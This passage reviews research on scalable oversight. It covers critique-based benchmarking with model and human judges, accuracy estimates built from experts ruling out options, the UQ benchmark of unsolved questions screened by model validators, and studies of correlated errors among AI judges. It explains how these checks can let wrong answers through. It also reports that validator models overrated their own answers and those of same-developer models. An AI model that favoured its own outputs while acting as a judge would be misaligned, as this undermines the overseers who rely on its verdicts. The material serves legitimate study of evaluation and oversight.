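The two sides may debate a critique for up to five turns each. Models that took no part in the debate then vote on the critique. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides, looking only at the disputed claim.

| What happens in the second stage | Result |
|---|---|
| The author accepts the answer, or the critique fails | The answerer wins |
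| The answerer gives up, or an incorrectness or obscurity critique succeeds | The author wins |
| The question turns out to be ill-posed, or nobody can settle the dispute | The case is dropped |

The results go into a formula like the one behind chess ratings:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(answerer strength − question difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

An answerer whose strength equals the difficulty wins half the time, and one whose strength is two units higher wins 88% of the time. The formula estimates difficulty from who wins, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard. Difficulty is the sum of a score for the question's author and an adjustment for the individual question. The author's score combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at catching errors. When an answer survives, the results don't show whether the question was easy or the author missed a mistake.

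### The test on eight models

Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 branches of mathematics. The four strongest models succeeded in every branch, and GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. After the first stage, 1,897 pairings of a question with another model remained. The answering model won 1,226 of them, and the model that wrote the question won 671.

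The model judges settled about 93% of the critiques of answers, and people decided 44. Including the preliminary experiments, people judged only 186 claims, and the work took about 90 hours.

When the researchers fitted the formula to some of the questions, it correctly predicted the outcome on the others 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answerer would win. The models' rankings also resembled their rankings on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). Much of this agreement could come from separating strong models from weak ones, because the four strongest models scored above 80% on all three competitions and the four weakest below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

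The researchers also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings barely changed. They conclude that judges much weaker than the models under test can still settle disputes about specific errors. But the human judges had decided so few cases that replacing them couldn't have changed the rankings much. Even GPT-3.5 usually reached the same verdict as the human judges on the cases they decided, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

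The questions were also within human understanding. Many resemble exercises for graduate students, and GPT-5.4, which stood in for an answer key, judged about 97–99% of the four strongest models' answers correct. The method still needs a test on questions that are hard for the best models.

### Surviving criticism is not the same as being right

If the verifier never upholds a false claim, an upheld incorrectness critique proves that an answer is wrong. An upheld obscurity critique doesn't prove this, because a badly explained answer can be right. If an answer survives, that proves only that the critics found nothing the verifier would uphold. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and point out that stronger critics can attack the same answers later.

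In the second stage, only the question's author critiques the answer. A wrong answer to one of GPT-3.5's questions therefore passes if GPT-3.5 misses the error.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If the critics find eight of the errors, the model scores 92, and two of the answers counted as correct are wrong. If they find only two, it scores 98, and eight of the answers counted as correct are wrong. Worse critics therefore give the model a higher score, and no one can tell why from the results.

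The available evidence on missed errors is incomplete. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of those from GPT-3.5, which got only 16% of its own answers right. These rates are listed with F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses. The two sets of figures are consistent only if all the agreements were of one kind, so the rates probably measure the share of alleged errors that were real, not the share of real errors that the critics missed.

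Marro and colleagues also compared surviving answers to the same question, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), but in only three of the 1,570 pairs from the four strongest models. This is encouraging, though the comparison misses any mistake that both models make.

As designed, the method ranks models but can't score overseers. The people who settle disputes are the final authority, so nothing checks whether they judge well. Researchers could show overseers the answers with upheld errors and count how many errors they find, but an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To prevent this, researchers would also need answers known to be right. If they used answers that had survived criticism, an overseer who found an error every critic had missed would lose a point for it.

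### Specialists who can only rule an option out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions using experts' judgements that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist can say that a patient's illness isn't heart disease, even though no doctor in the hospital may be able to diagnose it.

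Suppose each question has K options and each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, researchers have the right answer; otherwise they can rule out one wrong option, and the random choice makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out.

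Now take only the questions with a no, and let d be the share on which the model chose the ruled-out option. A model that is right never chooses it. A model that is wrong chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this was the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

d = (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)d.

If each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 2% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.02, or 94%, assuming it picks each wrong option equally often. It avoids the ruled-out option on 98% of the questions, but that figure leaves out about two thirds of its errors, which are on wrong options that nobody had ruled out.

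An exclusion carries less information than a right answer, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many exclusions for the same precision, where K is the number of options. That is about three times as many with four options and 94% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

#### When experts rule out only the obvious errors

The formula fails if the specialists choose which option to rule out. They will tend to choose one that looks plainly wrong, and the model will rarely have picked that option either. Suppose a model's true accuracy on four-option questions is 80%:

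| Option that specialists rule out | Share of the model's errors on it | d | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong option, drawn evenly | 33% | 6.7% | 80% |
| An obviously wrong one | 10% | 2% | 94% |
| The most tempting wrong one | 60% | 12% | 64% |

A rate of 2% can therefore come from a model that is right 94% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time. It can even come from a perfect model, if the specialists rule out the right option on 2% of the questions.

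For *CLImage* (2023), crowd workers saw a picture with four possible labels and picked one that didn't fit. They favoured some labels over others, and which ones depended on what the picture showed. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) suggests that they may have picked labels for things that looked very different from the picture. It also reports that 3.93% of their exclusions were wrong on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At that error rate, the formula would estimate a perfect classifier's accuracy at only 65%.

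Yin and colleagues avoid the problem of choice by picking the specialist at random. The exclusions can still become uneven if specialists decline to answer when unsure, because they will be unsure mainly about the tempting options. The paper cites existing methods for handling biased and mistaken exclusions but doesn't use them in its estimate.

#### Validation with artificial exclusions

For the paper's experiments, Yin and colleagues took question sets with existing keys and created the exclusions from the recorded answers, without involving specialists. They tested small OpenAI models, using enough exclusions to match the precision of 300 ordinary answers, or 120 for GPQA. The last column combines ordinary answers with exclusions.

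| Question set | Accuracy by the full key | Exclusions only | Ordinary answers and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA, extended version | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH, as multiple choice | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

On average, the estimates from exclusions alone were 2.8 points away from the full key's figure, compared with 1.9 points for ordinary answers alone and 1.4 points for the combination. The results were much noisier with many options. On Japanese company reports from 16 industries, exclusions alone gave an accuracy of 10.8% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary answers gave 19.4%.

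These results confirm the algebra, but they can't show whether real specialists would rule out options evenly and accurately, because the researchers drew the options at random themselves.

The method also works only if the specialist in the relevant field can recognize the correct answer. Asking all K specialists about a question would therefore give researchers an ordinary answer key. This makes the method suitable when the knowledge needed is divided among several experts, but not when nobody has it. GPQA is a poor fit because a question's four options usually belong to the same field, so the same specialist would have to judge them all.

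Unlike Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, this method can score overseers. The formula works for anyone who picks an option, so researchers could use the same exclusions to estimate the scores of the unaided overseers, the model and the assisted overseers (N, M and A), as long as none of them sees the exclusions. Small differences between these scores will be hard to detect. On 200 four-option questions, an overseer who is right 94% of the time will pick the ruled-out option about four times, and one who is right 90% of the time will pick it about seven times.

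### Unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes, then had models and people remove the unclear and easy ones. Most of the 500 are about mathematics and science, with some on subjects such as history and science fiction.

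Models called validators screen the answers, and people check those that pass. A validator first guesses which question an answer was written for and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It makes each judgement three times, and the answer fails if any judgement is unfavourable.

To measure how well this works, Nie and colleagues ran validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, of which about 13% matched the key. The validator whose approvals were most often right required two models to agree. Of the answers it accepted, 40% matched the key, but it rejected three quarters of all the matching answers. (These figures are approximate because the exam's own key contains many errors.)

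Simple validators overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer. Validators also ranked the models differently, and four of the five models that supplied the answers came first according to at least one of six validators. Nie and colleagues therefore warn against using validators alone to rank models. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes a more modest use for validators in research mathematics, picking the best of several candidate solutions, which they can do even if none is right.

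Validators passed at least one answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People could check 91 of these questions, and they found that 10 had a right answer. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validators missed. Wrong answers are probably overrepresented among the checked questions, because proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right. The success rate among the 144 is between 7%, if none of the 53 unchecked questions has a right answer, and 44%, if all of them do.

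The project's leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, lists nine models and still shows 10 solved questions. GPT-5 passed the validators on 88 questions, more than any other model, but people have confirmed none of its answers. That may be only because few have been checked, since the leaderboard doesn't show how many of GPT-5's answers people have examined. All nine models date from 2025, so the total is a poor guide to what current models could solve.

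The leaderboard ranks models by confirmed solutions, but the top three have only four, three and two, too few for a reliable ranking. The set is even less ready for scoring overseers. An overseer who rejected the answers to all 91 checked questions would be correct on 81, or 89%. A balanced test could use only 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

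### When all the critics share a blind spot

Adding critics helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different developers, were each right 91–93% of the time. Pairs of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. This implies that when one model in a pair is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

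The researchers convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges. For these three models ρ is 0.56, so they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also made ten judges by giving two prompts to each of five smaller models with openly available weights. Those ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

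A unanimous vote can also be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong 5.1% of the time. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Neither study tested critics searching for a specific error, so blind spots may be less common in that task.

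In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a blind spot shared by the models can cause right answers to be rejected as well as let wrong ones survive. Suppose every model but one has learned the same false lemma. The exception gives a right answer that contradicts the lemma, and the model that wrote the question claims the answer is wrong. The model judges unanimously uphold that claim, and no person sees the case. An upheld claim is therefore evidence of a real error only if the judges are reliable. The same thing could happen in a debate experiment if the judge and both debaters believed the lemma.

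Partitioned supervision is vulnerable to misconceptions that specialists share. If a shared misconception makes them rule out the right option on 2% of four-option questions, a perfect model loses six points, whereas it would lose two points if an ordinary key had the same error rate. A model with the same misconception avoids the right option and loses nothing on those questions. People can still catch a wrong answer to one of the unsolved questions after every validator has accepted it, but only if they know enough to check it and don't share the mistake.

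Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that six strong judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models by themselves. Weak models may therefore be more useful as extra critics than as extra voters, because one critic is enough to expose an error if a reliable judge can confirm it.

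Researchers can also estimate how many errors get past the critics by running the same procedure on questions that formal proofs or later events have already settled. They would hide the outcomes from the critics and judges, then count how many wrong answers the judges accepted and how many right ones they rejected. Those rates would be only a rough guide to questions that nobody can answer, because the critics may miss different kinds of errors there.
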